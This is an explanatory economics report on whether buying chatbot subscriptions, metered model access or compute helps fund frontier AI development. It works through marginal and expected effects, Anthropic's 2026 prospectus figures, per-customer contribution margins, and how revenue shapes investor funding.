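# Does buying AI model access or computing power sustain frontier AI development?

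## What the question is and what is being bought

Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is paying a company that also trains new AI models. Does the $20 speed up the arrival of a model more capable than today's best? *Frontier development* means the research and training aimed at producing such a model. Businesses that build software on existing models face the same question with larger sums, and so do organisations that rent or buy the computing power that AI runs on.

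Subscribers get more use of better models. According to Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), a subscriber to OpenAI's $20 ChatGPT plan could send up to 1,280 messages a day before dropping to a weaker model, while a free user got ten messages every five hours. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers. Most people do not pay. The Bank of America Institute found from the bank's customer transactions that only about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February 2026, though many other people use a paid version at work. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI introduced subscriptions because computing power was short and the company needed a way to keep the site usable, and that the revenue was a side effect.

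### Who sells what

AI companies sell *model access*, the paid use of a model that stays on machines the companies own or rent. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for a capped amount of use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists a free tier and tiers at $20, $100 and $200 in *Plans & pricing*. With metered use, the customer's own software sends requests to the model, and the customer pays per *token*, the small unit of text, code or image that a model reads and writes.

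Most individuals are familiar with subscriptions, but businesses paying per use account for a majority of Anthropic's revenue, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) puts subscriptions at roughly 10% of revenue. About 250 organisations spend $10 million a year or more with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), so conclusions about one $20 subscriber may not apply to them.

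*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent it out by the hour or under multi-year contracts. Chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD sell chips to cloud providers, AI companies and anyone else with a data centre.

A payment to one of these companies can end up as revenue for another, because they do business with one another. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it compute, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI.

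Still, buying compute does not necessarily fund frontier development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's research, training and serving of customers together used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A hospital that rents chips to analyse scans adds to the demand for compute, but that doesn't have to lead anyone to train a frontier model.

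### Training and inference

A model is a very large collection of numbers. *Training* sets these numbers. The model produces outputs for enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm measures how far off the outputs are or how well they score on a task, then adjusts the numbers slightly, over and over. *Inference* means running the finished model, with its numbers fixed, to answer a request. Every message the $20 subscriber sends requires inference.

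Developing a new model takes far more work than its final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and basic research. Frontier development includes any of this work that aims to produce more capable models.

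Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a chip that can do one can often do the other. Chips also outlast the job a company first bought them for. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $800 million to acquire. The final training run used up about $40 million, counting energy and the value the chips lost during the run. Afterward, the same chips could serve customers or help train something else. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company does not disclose how it decides how to divide it.

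Not all computing power suits both training and inference. Training a large model uses thousands of chips connected by a fast network, often for weeks, whereas inference can run on small, separate groups of chips. Companies also arrange some capacity for inference that may be of little use for training. Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending* mentions a partnership between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras for very fast inference in coding models.

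Chips that a company installs to serve subscribers may later train a new model. But while chips are scarce, subscribers' requests may occupy machines that researchers want to use. It isn't obvious in advance which effect matters more.

### Three questions that look like one

People who ask whether their subscription "funds AI development" may be asking any of these:

1. Do customers as a whole sustain frontier development?
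2. Does one more purchase add to it?
3. Is the buyer responsible for the result?

OpenAI says that its customers, taken as a whole, do sustain its development of frontier AI. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes a cycle in which "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". She makes the same claim about revenue from growing use in *The work now within reach*. This is decent evidence of what the company plans to do with its revenue, but weaker evidence of what would happen without customers, since a company that spends this heavily wants investors to believe the spending will pay for itself. AI companies also get money from investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. It could keep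 training models for a while if its customers left, although investors presumably supplied that money because they expected customers.

Even if the answer is yes, a single subscription may not have a detectable effect. Suppose a company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, half of which covers the cost of serving them. The company spends the remaining $1.2 billion on frontier development and has no other money. Development would stop if every subscriber left, but losing one would cut the budget by only $120, or one part in ten million. If the next model would have taken a year and the work slows in proportion to the budget, the model would arrive about three seconds late.

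Nobody could detect those three seconds in the company's records, because thousands of subscribers might come and go in a day, and one late delivery of chips could move the date by weeks. The proportions at real companies are even smaller. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and $240 is roughly one 200-millionth of that.

### Marginal, average and expected effects

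The *average effect* of a purchase is the total effect of all purchases divided by their number. At the invented company it is $120 of frontier development per subscriber. The *marginal effect* is the difference one more purchase makes. This is also $120 in the example, but only because the company spends every spare dollar on development.

Under a different assumption, the average and marginal effects of a subscription can differ. For example, investors might top up the research budget to a fixed amount as long as the company has roughly 10 million subscribers, and withdraw if it loses most of them. One cancellation would then not change the budget, so the marginal effect of a subscription would be zero. The average effect would be unchanged, because a mass departure would still end the work.

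The answer also depends on what would have happened without the payment. A person who stops paying might keep using inference on the free tier. In the forum discussion *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?*, one person said they had cancelled ChatGPT partly because Claude had become available in Europe. If that person then subscribed to Claude, the money moved from one frontier developer to another, and the effect on frontier development overall could be much smaller than the effect on OpenAI.

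*Elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one per cent. If 1% more revenue leads a company to spend 0.5% more on frontier development, the elasticity of that spending with respect to revenue is 0.5. For a purchase of ordinary size at the invented company,

marginal effect ≈ elasticity × average effect,

so an elasticity of 0.5 gives $60 instead of $120. The elasticity could also exceed one. This would happen if growing revenue persuaded investors to put in more than the customers did, and each subscription would then count for more than its share.

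The *expected effect* is the sum of the possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. It matters when a company changes its plans in large steps. If the invented company buys compute only in blocks of $100 million, it takes about 833,000 subscribers at $120 each to pay for a block, so almost every cancellation makes no difference. But a subscriber doesn't know how close the total is to the point where the company drops a block. If every position is equally likely, there is about one chance in 833,000 that a given cancellation causes the company to drop a block, and that chance multiplied by $100 million is again $120. An effect that is almost certainly zero can therefore have the same expected size as the average effect, though philosophers and economists dispute how well this reasoning applies to real markets.

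The numbers above are not enough to determine whether a buyer is responsible for what follows. Someone may object to taking part even if their $20 changes nothing. It may also not be wrong to speed up the next model, if that model turns out to be a good thing. In the same forum discussion, people describe leaving ChatGPT after well-known safety researchers had left OpenAI. They cared more about what sort of company they were paying than about how much sooner its next model would arrive.

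### Four ways a purchase could matter

The most obvious way a purchase can sustain AI development is by giving the company money to spend on research, once it has covered the cost of serving the customer. A heavy user on a fixed monthly fee may leave nothing over, or may cost the company more than the fee brings in. Megalaa and colleagues point out that companies subsidise these plans heavily and treat them partly as marketing.

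A purchase also adds a little to the growth figures investors use to judge a company's prospects, which can help the company raise money even if it loses money on the sale. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* similarly argues that a model that never earns back its cost still attracts customers and helps its developer raise money for the next one. A commenter in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* guessed that a subscription's main value to OpenAI was as a sign of growth and willingness to pay. If the guess is right, counting only the $20 leaves out most of the purchase's effect.

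Buying access can also support frontier development by influencing how much computing capacity AI companies order. They order chips and data centres well before they need them, and Tom's Hardware describes some Anthropic capacity ordered 12 to 18 months ahead. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that companies have to commit before they know how much customers will use. Today's subscriptions therefore affect capacity mostly through forecasts of demand. Once the chips are running, the company can use them for research as well as for serving customers, and it may owe the money either way. Committing before demand is known is a financial risk, and Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers, unlike Anthropic, can walk away.

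Finally, the more people will pay for a capable model, the more a company stands to gain by building a better one, even if it has not yet sold them anything. Demand can also influence what companies research. Friar says that customers' needs help guide OpenAI's research, and according to Daily Sabah, Anthropic's early focus on training its models to write code brought it a steady stream of business customers. More research aimed at customers' needs may or may not speed up progress at the frontier.

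Adding the four effects together can count some spending twice. If investors pay for chips because they have seen subscriptions grow, their money and the new capacity are the same spending at two stages.

People disagree about whether faster frontier development would be good. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* treats it as a benefit, since more capable and cheaper models make more work worth doing. Mowshowitz thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and complains that Anthropic plays down the danger in its prospectus. Anthropic does warn there of existential risks to humanity, and The Indian Express reports that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while racing to meet demand for Claude. Whether a subscriber should welcome or regret any effect on the pace of development depends on their view of this question, but the size of the effect does not. This report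 therefore takes up the causal question first, without assuming that faster development is good or bad.

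## Where a customer's payment goes inside an AI company

For every dollar Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, it spent about 15 cents running Claude for paying customers. Another 20 cents went to marketing and to the companies that resell Claude. Research and development took roughly 60 cents, and everything else took about 10. The total is slightly more than a dollar because the company made a small operating loss.

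These figures come directly or by subtraction from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim statements are unaudited.

### Following the dollar

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
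|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16bn | $16.29bn | Filing |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33bn | $8.95bn | Filing |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02bn | $2.38bn | Filing |
| Sales, marketing and partner fees | $0.12bn | $3.2bn | Filing, as reported by Hindustan Times |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
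| Operating loss | $2.14bn | $0.69bn | Filing |

The rows overlap and do not add up to a total, because Anthropic spreads the cost of its chips over serving, research and marketing.

Anthropic spent 88 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2025. A year later it spent 15 cents, because revenue had grown 14-fold and the cost of serving only 2.3-fold. More efficient models explain some of the drop. But Anthropic also had more demand than its chips could handle, and Tom's Hardware suspects that this shortage held down serving costs.

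When a business buys Claude through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, and fees to partners of all kinds rose by $2.7 billion in a year. That is about 17 of the 20 cents. Anthropic books the fees as a marketing expense, but they go up with every sale a partner makes, unlike an advertising budget.

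The 60 cents for research and development is my least direct figure in the sense that it needs a step of arithmetic.

*Anthropic's S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus by the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, calculates that counting half of research and development as a cost of serving customers would cut Anthropic's margin for the half-year from 85% to about 55.5%. That half was therefore about 30 cents per dollar of revenue, so all research and development cost about 60 cents per dollar, or $9.7 billion.

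At least $5.93 billion of that was compute. Tom's Hardware calculated this figure by subtracting the cost of revenue and the most that free use could have cost from Anthropic's total compute spending. Both subtracted amounts are upper limits, so the result is a minimum. The $5.93 billion is 66% of Anthropic's total compute spending, up from about 52% a year earlier.

Not all of this is frontier development. The estimate includes Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, which is probably large. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Software companies also generally record the cost of building ordinary product features as research and development. So less than 60 cents of a customer's dollar goes towards more capable models, and the published accounts don't allow a closer figure.

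### How much of the research customers cover

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had about 2 cents left from each dollar of revenue after paying for model serving, partner fees and marketing. That came to little more than $20 million, while compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion, so investors paid for nearly all of that compute.

A year later Anthropic had 66 cents left from each dollar, or about $10.7 billion, which was more than its entire research and development spending. It also took in $3.93 billion more cash than it paid out in running costs, although NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* notes that the company attributed part of the improvement to the timing of receipts and payments. Customers as a whole could now pay for Anthropic's current research, but this doesn't show whether they can pay for the far larger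 amounts of compute it has ordered for later years.

The 85% margin makes the business look more comfortable than it is. A conventional software company can sell the same program for years, but at Anthropic, models released within the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. OnlyCFO asks how much research the company needs to keep its existing revenue. If Anthropic stopped developing models, it would save 60 cents on the dollar for a while, but customers would presumably then leave for a competitor's newer model. Part of its research spending is therefore better understood as a cost of keeping current customers than as surplus it chooses to spend on the future.

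OpenAI has postponed its share listing until next year and has published nothing comparable. The best available figures for its finances are from 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The newsletter describes the underlying statement as audited, but it became public through a leak to the journalist Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified, rather than through a filing. The figures warrant the same caution as unaudited ones because nobody outside the company can check them against the full accounts.

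On those figures, OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar it earned in 2025. Anthropic spent about $2.84 per dollar earned in the first half of 2025 and $1.04 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's customers did not cover its costs in 2025, but Anthropic's figures suggest that such a gap can nearly close within a year.

The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the partner's share as an expense, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of roughly 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The choice affects every ratio in this section. If Anthropic left $2.7 billion of partner fees out of its revenue, the same research spending would take about 72 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 60.

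### What one more customer adds

The averages above describe all of Anthropic's customers together. For a single purchase, the relevant quantity is the *contribution margin*, which is what remains of the payment after the costs that this particular customer causes:

contribution margin = price − extra serving cost − fees.

Research, salaries and most marketing don't appear in the formula because the company would pay for them with or without this customer.

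Anthropic does not publish margins for individual customers, so the cases below rest on assumptions. They use the late-2026 list prices in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much. The assumed cost of serving is 15 cents for each dollar of use at these prices, which is close to Anthropic's average cost per dollar of revenue.

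Suppose a business sends 1.25 billion tokens a month to Opus 5.5 and gets 250 million back, for a bill of $10,000, and buys through a cloud marketplace that keeps 30%. (The cloud companies' average cut would have been about 35% if they had received all $2.7 billion in partner fees, but other partners received some of it.) A light subscriber pays $20 a month and uses Sonnet 5.5 for a few conversations a week, with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output. A heavy subscriber pays $200 a month and has Opus 5.5 working on a large software project for much of the day, with 400 million tokens of input and 60 million of output. Card processing costs $1 for the light subscriber and $6 for the heavy one.

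| Monthly figures | Price paid | Use at list price | Extra serving cost | Fees | Contribution margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, through a marketplace | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,500 | $3,000 | $5,500 |
| Same business, buying directly | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,500 | $0 | $8,500 |
| Light subscriber | $20 | $4 | $0.60 | $1 | $18.40 |
| Heavy subscriber | $200 | $2,800 | $420 | $6 | −$226 |

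The company keeps 92% of the light subscriber's fee, a larger share than it keeps of the business customer's payment. It loses money on the heavy subscriber, and it needs about 12 light subscribers to cover the loss on one heavy subscriber. When the business buys through the marketplace, $3,000 that Anthropic would otherwise have kept goes to a cloud company.

The weakest assumption is the 15-cent serving cost. Anthropic pays for most of its chips whether or not anyone uses them, so a request that arrives while some are idle costs little more than electricity. When they are all busy, the company can rent more at short notice, but it said this short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and total compute spending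 by about $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue, compared with an average of 55 cents per dollar in the first half of the year. The compute figures include research, so they don't measure the cost of serving one more customer, but they are a reason to doubt that it stays at 15 cents when demand exceeds capacity. If that cost doubled, the business buying through the marketplace would leave $4,000 instead of $5,500.

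### Subscriptions and free use

In the example, the company loses $226 a month on the heavy subscriber, who pays $200 for tokens that would cost $2,800 on the metered price list. People often value a subscriber's use at list price, which would put the loss at $2,600. That overstates the loss because the list price includes a large margin over the cost of serving. With these assumptions, a $200 subscriber could use almost $1,300 of tokens at list price before the company lost anything.

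*Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, by Megalaa and colleagues, compares what subscribers get for their money under each company's usage limits. The comparison doesn't measure what either company spends to provide that use, because a company with cheaper inference could offer several times as much at the same cost.

Valuing use at list price can also overstate what a metered customer would have paid. A coding agent repeatedly sends much of the same text to the model, and Anthropic charges less for input it has already processed. Large customers negotiate discounts too. Because of discounts and generous subscriptions, Anthropic's customers use more than a dollar's worth of tokens at list price for each dollar they pay, so the cost per dollar of list price is probably below 15 cents on average.

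The list price is closer to the real cost of serving a heavy subscriber when every chip is busy and the subscriber's requests displace a metered customer. If that customer would have paid $2,800, the company gives up $2,800 of revenue to serve someone paying $200. Anthropic says that demand for Claude has consistently exceeded its available compute, so this could realistically happen, though usage limits let the company hold subscribers back when it is short of chips.

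Anthropic's subscriptions as a whole almost certainly didn't lose money in the first half of 2026. Customers who paid by use supplied around 80% of revenue, according to The Indian Express, which leaves about $3.3 billion from subscriptions. Serving all paying customers cost $2.38 billion, so subscriptions brought in more than the cost of serving subscribers, even if pay-by-use customers had cost nothing to serve. This fits with Megalaa and colleagues' remark that companies subsidise the plans heavily, if the subsidy means a discount from the list price and not a loss. However, their estimate that subscriptions make up about 10% of revenue looks too low. Sacra puts the share at 21%, or $6.9 billion, for the first nine months of 2026.

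Free users bring in no direct revenue but still need inference. The Decoder's November 2025 article *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* describes internal figures that put Anthropic's 2024 margin at minus 94% counting only paying users and minus 109% including free users. Free use therefore cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. By the first half of 2026 it cost at most 4 cents, mostly because revenue from paying customers had grown much faster than free use.

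The free tier also changes how much the company gains or loses when someone cancels. If the light subscriber stays as a free user and makes half as many requests, the company loses the $18.40 margin and spends another 30 cents a month serving them. If the heavy subscriber does the same and hits the free tier's limits, the company is more than $200 a month better off.

### Whether the margin becomes research

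The effect of a purchase through this route is

extra research spending = contribution margin × the share of an extra dollar of margin that goes to research.

The formula's second term is the share of one extra dollar that goes to research, which may differ from the average share in the accounts. Anthropic's research and development bill was about 90% of what it had left after serving, fees and marketing. If that average also applied to an extra dollar, the light subscriber would add more than $16 a month to research.

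The share of total revenue a company spends on research can differ greatly from the share it spends of any additional revenue. Suppose a company expects to sell $16 billion this year, sets a research budget of $10 billion, and hires researchers and reserves chips to match. Sales then come in $100 million above the forecast, but the company still spends $10 billion on research and puts the additional money in the bank. It has spent an average of 62 cents of each dollar of revenue on research, but none of the extra $100 million. The following year, the company might take the strong sales as a sign of further growth and raise the research budget by $300 million, three times the extra revenue that prompted the increase.

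Asking which dollars paid for what doesn't help either, because money is *fungible*, meaning that one dollar can stand in for any other. If Anthropic promised subscribers that their fees would pay only for the servers that answer their questions, it could move the investors' money it would otherwise have spent on those servers to research. The promise would matter only if subscribers' fees exceeded the whole serving bill, or if the company changed its total research spending to keep the promise.

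Changes over time are a little more informative than averages. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose by $15.1 billion and its estimated spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose by $4.7 billion, or 31 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. The average fell from $1.03 per dollar of revenue to 36 cents over the same period, so a prediction based on the 2025 average would have been about three times too high. The 31 cents isn't a causal estimate, because investors also supplied much more money during that year, and the research itself increased revenue by producing better models that brought in more customers.

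An extra dollar seems to have had little immediate effect on Anthropic's research in 2026. The company still held most of the money it had ever raised, was short of chips, and had ordered much of its computing capacity a year or more in advance. More subscribers would not have shortened the security delay to its new model either, which lasted more than a month, according to The Indian Express.

On the other hand, the $5.0 billion of short-term compute shows that Anthropic can turn money into computing power within a quarter if it accepts a high price. It did so even though the expense helped push it from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. If Anthropic serves customers with these rented chips, its researchers can keep the chips they already have, and more revenue makes the rent easier to afford.

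Some of the margin may go back to customers through lower prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company under pressure from competitors might use an extra dollar to lower its prices instead of increasing its research budget.

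The share for a purchase made today is therefore probably close to zero for the first few months and larger over a year or two, once new budgets reflect the revenue. If it eventually reached one half, the light subscriber would add about $9 a month to research, and the business buying through a marketplace would add $2,750. The heavy subscriber would reduce research spending by $113. By this estimate, someone could avoid funding the next Claude model by using a subscription as heavily as its limits allow, although Anthropic would still count their $200 in the growth figures it shows investors.

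## How revenue changes what investors supply

A customer's payment can also help fund research by attracting investment, even when the company loses money on the sale. Investors buy shares mostly for future profits, and growing sales are some of the best evidence that those profits will come. When that evidence improves, investors pay more for each share, so the company can raise more money without selling a larger stake.

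Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows how much the share price affects the amount a company raises. Anthropic (2026) received $91.6 billion from about 1.1 billion new shares sold to the public at $83 each. It sold another 313 million to seven technology companies for $26.0 billion, for a total of $117.6 billion. The company had first proposed a price between $70 and $78, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At $70, the same shares would have raised about $18 billion less.

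### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, put numbers on this route in 2025. He wanted to know how much a subscriber would have to donate to AI safety charities to cancel the harm of paying for a chatbot. He therefore assumed that faster frontier development is harmful, because he thinks it could end with an AI that kills everyone. His model has four steps:

1. An extra dollar of revenue raises the company's valuation, meaning what investors think the whole company is worth. Dickens's middle estimate was $7, the usual ratio for start-ups in 2025. Anthropic's latest funding round at the time valued it at 36 times revenue, but he put the difference down to high hopes for future products.
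2. The higher valuation lets the company raise and spend more. He assumed that companies raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation.
3. Dividing the extra spending by the spending of all frontier AI companies gives the purchase's share of the total. He estimated the total at $66 billion for 2026.
4. Multiplying that share by the cost of cancelling all the harm these companies do gives the donation. He guessed that AI safety groups spend $30 million to $100 million a year and would need 10 to 100 times as much, or somewhere between $300 million and $10 billion.

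As a formula,

donation per dollar = (valuation ÷ revenue) × (money raised ÷ valuation) × (cost of cancelling the harm ÷ industry spending).

With a value from the middle of each input's range, a dollar of revenue adds $7 to the valuation and 70 cents to spending, and the matching donation is about 2 cents. Dickens's full calculation uses a range of values for each input and works out the matching donation for many combinations. The median is 6 cents per dollar and the mean is 87 cents, which come to $1.20 and about $17 a month for a $20 monthly subscription.

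The mean is so much higher because a few extreme combinations account for most of it. Suppose the right donation is 6 cents in nineteen of twenty equally likely cases and $16.26 in the other. The median is then 6 cents and the mean is 87 cents, although 87 cents isn't the right donation in any of the twenty.

Multiplying uncertain numbers together tends to produce lopsided results like this, since the product can't fall below zero but can become very large when several inputs are high at once. Such products often follow a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the result has the familiar bell shape. For a lognormal,

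mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Dickens's ratio of 14.5 would make σ about 2.3, and the highest 5% of cases would then supply about three-quarters of the mean. Someone who cares about expected effects should use the mean, but it depends mostly on the cases we know least about.

The third and fourth steps are too weak to update. Dickens's figure for the whole industry is $66 billion, but the fundraising figures he lists would give $84 billion, and both totals now look low. Anthropic alone had $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year from 30 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Dickens calls the cost of cancelling the harm the hardest number to estimate, and that estimate also assumes that enough money would make AI safe, which he doesn't believe. The first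 two steps don't require a view on whether AI development is harmful, and much better figures for them now exist.

### The first two steps with late-2026 figures

Khaleej Times reports that the offering price values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims on shares, and that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $81 billion on 31 October. The table also includes the previous funding round, in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The revenue figure for that round is the run rate Anthropic told investors it would pass by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

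| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $965bn | $1,500bn |
| Run-rate revenue | $50bn (forecast for July) | $81bn |
| Valuation per dollar of revenue | $19.30 | $18.50 |
| Money raised by the company | $65bn | $117.6bn |
| Money raised as a share of valuation | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Money raised per dollar of revenue | $1.30 | $1.45 |

The November calculation is

$18.50 × 7.8% ≈ $1.45.

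That is about twice the 70 cents from the middle of Dickens's ranges. If a subscriber's $20 a month counts as $240 of run-rate revenue, it corresponds to about $350 of investment.

But the valuation cancels out of this calculation. Multiplying valuation ÷ revenue by money raised ÷ valuation gives money raised ÷ revenue, which is $117.6 billion ÷ $81 billion, or $1.45 per dollar of revenue. The answer would be the same with the $1.1 trillion valuation, which leaves out options and similar claims.

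The $1.45 is therefore an average that spreads investors' money evenly over revenue, whether or not the revenue influenced their decision. A start-up with no customers can raise money too, and its average would be infinite. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, and later put its annualised revenue at $50 billion. That is $2.44 per dollar of revenue, but it doesn't show that a dollar spent on ChatGPT attracts more investment than a dollar spent on Claude, because OpenAI was losing far more money and needed more from investors.

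The marginal effect depends on how much less investors would have supplied if revenue had been slightly lower. That amount could be well below $1.45 or above it.

### What investors are paying for

In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue had grown 45% in three months. They had expected a valuation of roughly $2 trillion, but after the meeting some of them discussed $1.5 trillion because growth had slowed from more than 100% in the previous quarter, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*. A sell-off in technology shares also contributed to the lower valuation.

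This is hard to see from the *revenue multiple*, the valuation divided by annual revenue. Realtid's *Investerare prutar på Anthropic*, a Swedish report on the same meeting, converted third-quarter revenue to an annual rate of $67 billion and calculated a multiple of about 30 at the old valuation and 22 at the new one. Someone who had multiplied the third quarter's extra revenue by 30 would have predicted a large rise in the valuation.

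Investors are mostly paying for sales that haven't happened. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, valued Anthropic at $1.45 trillion in November, and his most important assumption was that its revenue would reach $1 trillion in ten years, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View*. Revenue would have to grow by 28.6% a year to reach that level from $81 billion.

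Suppose Anthropic's valuation rises and falls in proportion to the revenue investors expect in ten years, and sales come in 1% higher than they otherwise would have. That is about $0.8 billion of run-rate revenue. The effect on the valuation depends on how investors interpret it:

- If they think it is a blip, they leave the ten-year forecast alone and the valuation hardly moves.
- If they think sales will stay 1% higher but grow no faster, the valuation rises by 1%. That is $18.50 per extra dollar, the same as the average.
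- If they also raise their growth forecast slightly, from 28.6% to 28.7% a year, revenue in ten years is 1.8% higher and each extra dollar adds about $33.

If Anthropic always sold shares worth 7.8% of its valuation, it would raise nothing, $1.45 and about $2.60 per dollar of revenue in those three cases. Dickens argued that the importance of growth makes little difference in the short term, because an extra dollar of revenue this year is also an extra dollar of growth over last year. That is true, but the extra dollar can matter more or less than the average dollar, depending on what investors infer from it about later years.

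A purchase that investors already expect can have the same marginal effect on the valuation as one that surprises them. By June, for example, Anthropic had told investors to expect $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter, and it earned $11.6 billion. Only $0.7 billion of that was news, but the rest still depended on customers making the expected purchases. If a customer whom investors were counting on cancels, revenue falls short by that customer's payment, and the shortfall is news to investors.

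A more serious problem for the revenue route is that some investors care more about the quality of a company's research than about its revenue. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, told Khaleej Times that most of the value will go to "whoever is at the frontier". An investor who thinks this way will treat a better model as stronger evidence than another quarter of sales. They can still use revenue to judge whether people will pay for frontier models, but they may keep funding a company through a weak quarter if they think its next model will be the best.

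### Whether a higher valuation leads to more spending

A company whose valuation rises by 10% can sell the same fraction of itself and raise 10% more. It can also sell a smaller fraction and raise the same amount, in which case existing shareholders gain and the research budget doesn't change. Dickens's second step assumes that the company sells the same fraction. But in October, when people expected Anthropic to be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gave a single figure of roughly $100 billion for the shares Anthropic hoped to sell. This suggests that the company was aiming for a sum of money more than a fraction of its shares. The sum wasn't completely fixed, since Anthropic sold more shares than first planned when demand was strong.

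The valuation can also rise without the company selling anything. Once shares are on the market, most trades are between investors, and the company gets nothing from them. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Anthropic had sold its new shares at that price instead of $83, it would have received another $20 billion, but that gain went to the buyers. On 3 December the shares rose 9.3%, adding about $140 billion to the company's market value, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. About a week earlier they had traded as low as $73.85.

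Anthropic's rising valuation made its accounts look worse before the listing. The company had borrowed from investors through *convertible notes*, loans that the lender can swap for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the borrower. According to Hindustan Times, notes and similar instruments account for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026. The company didn't pay out any of that $72.4 billion in cash.

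A high share price helps the company indirectly. The company can pay staff partly in shares, use them to buy other companies, and sell more of them later. These benefits could be large, but they come when the company chooses, not when a customer pays.

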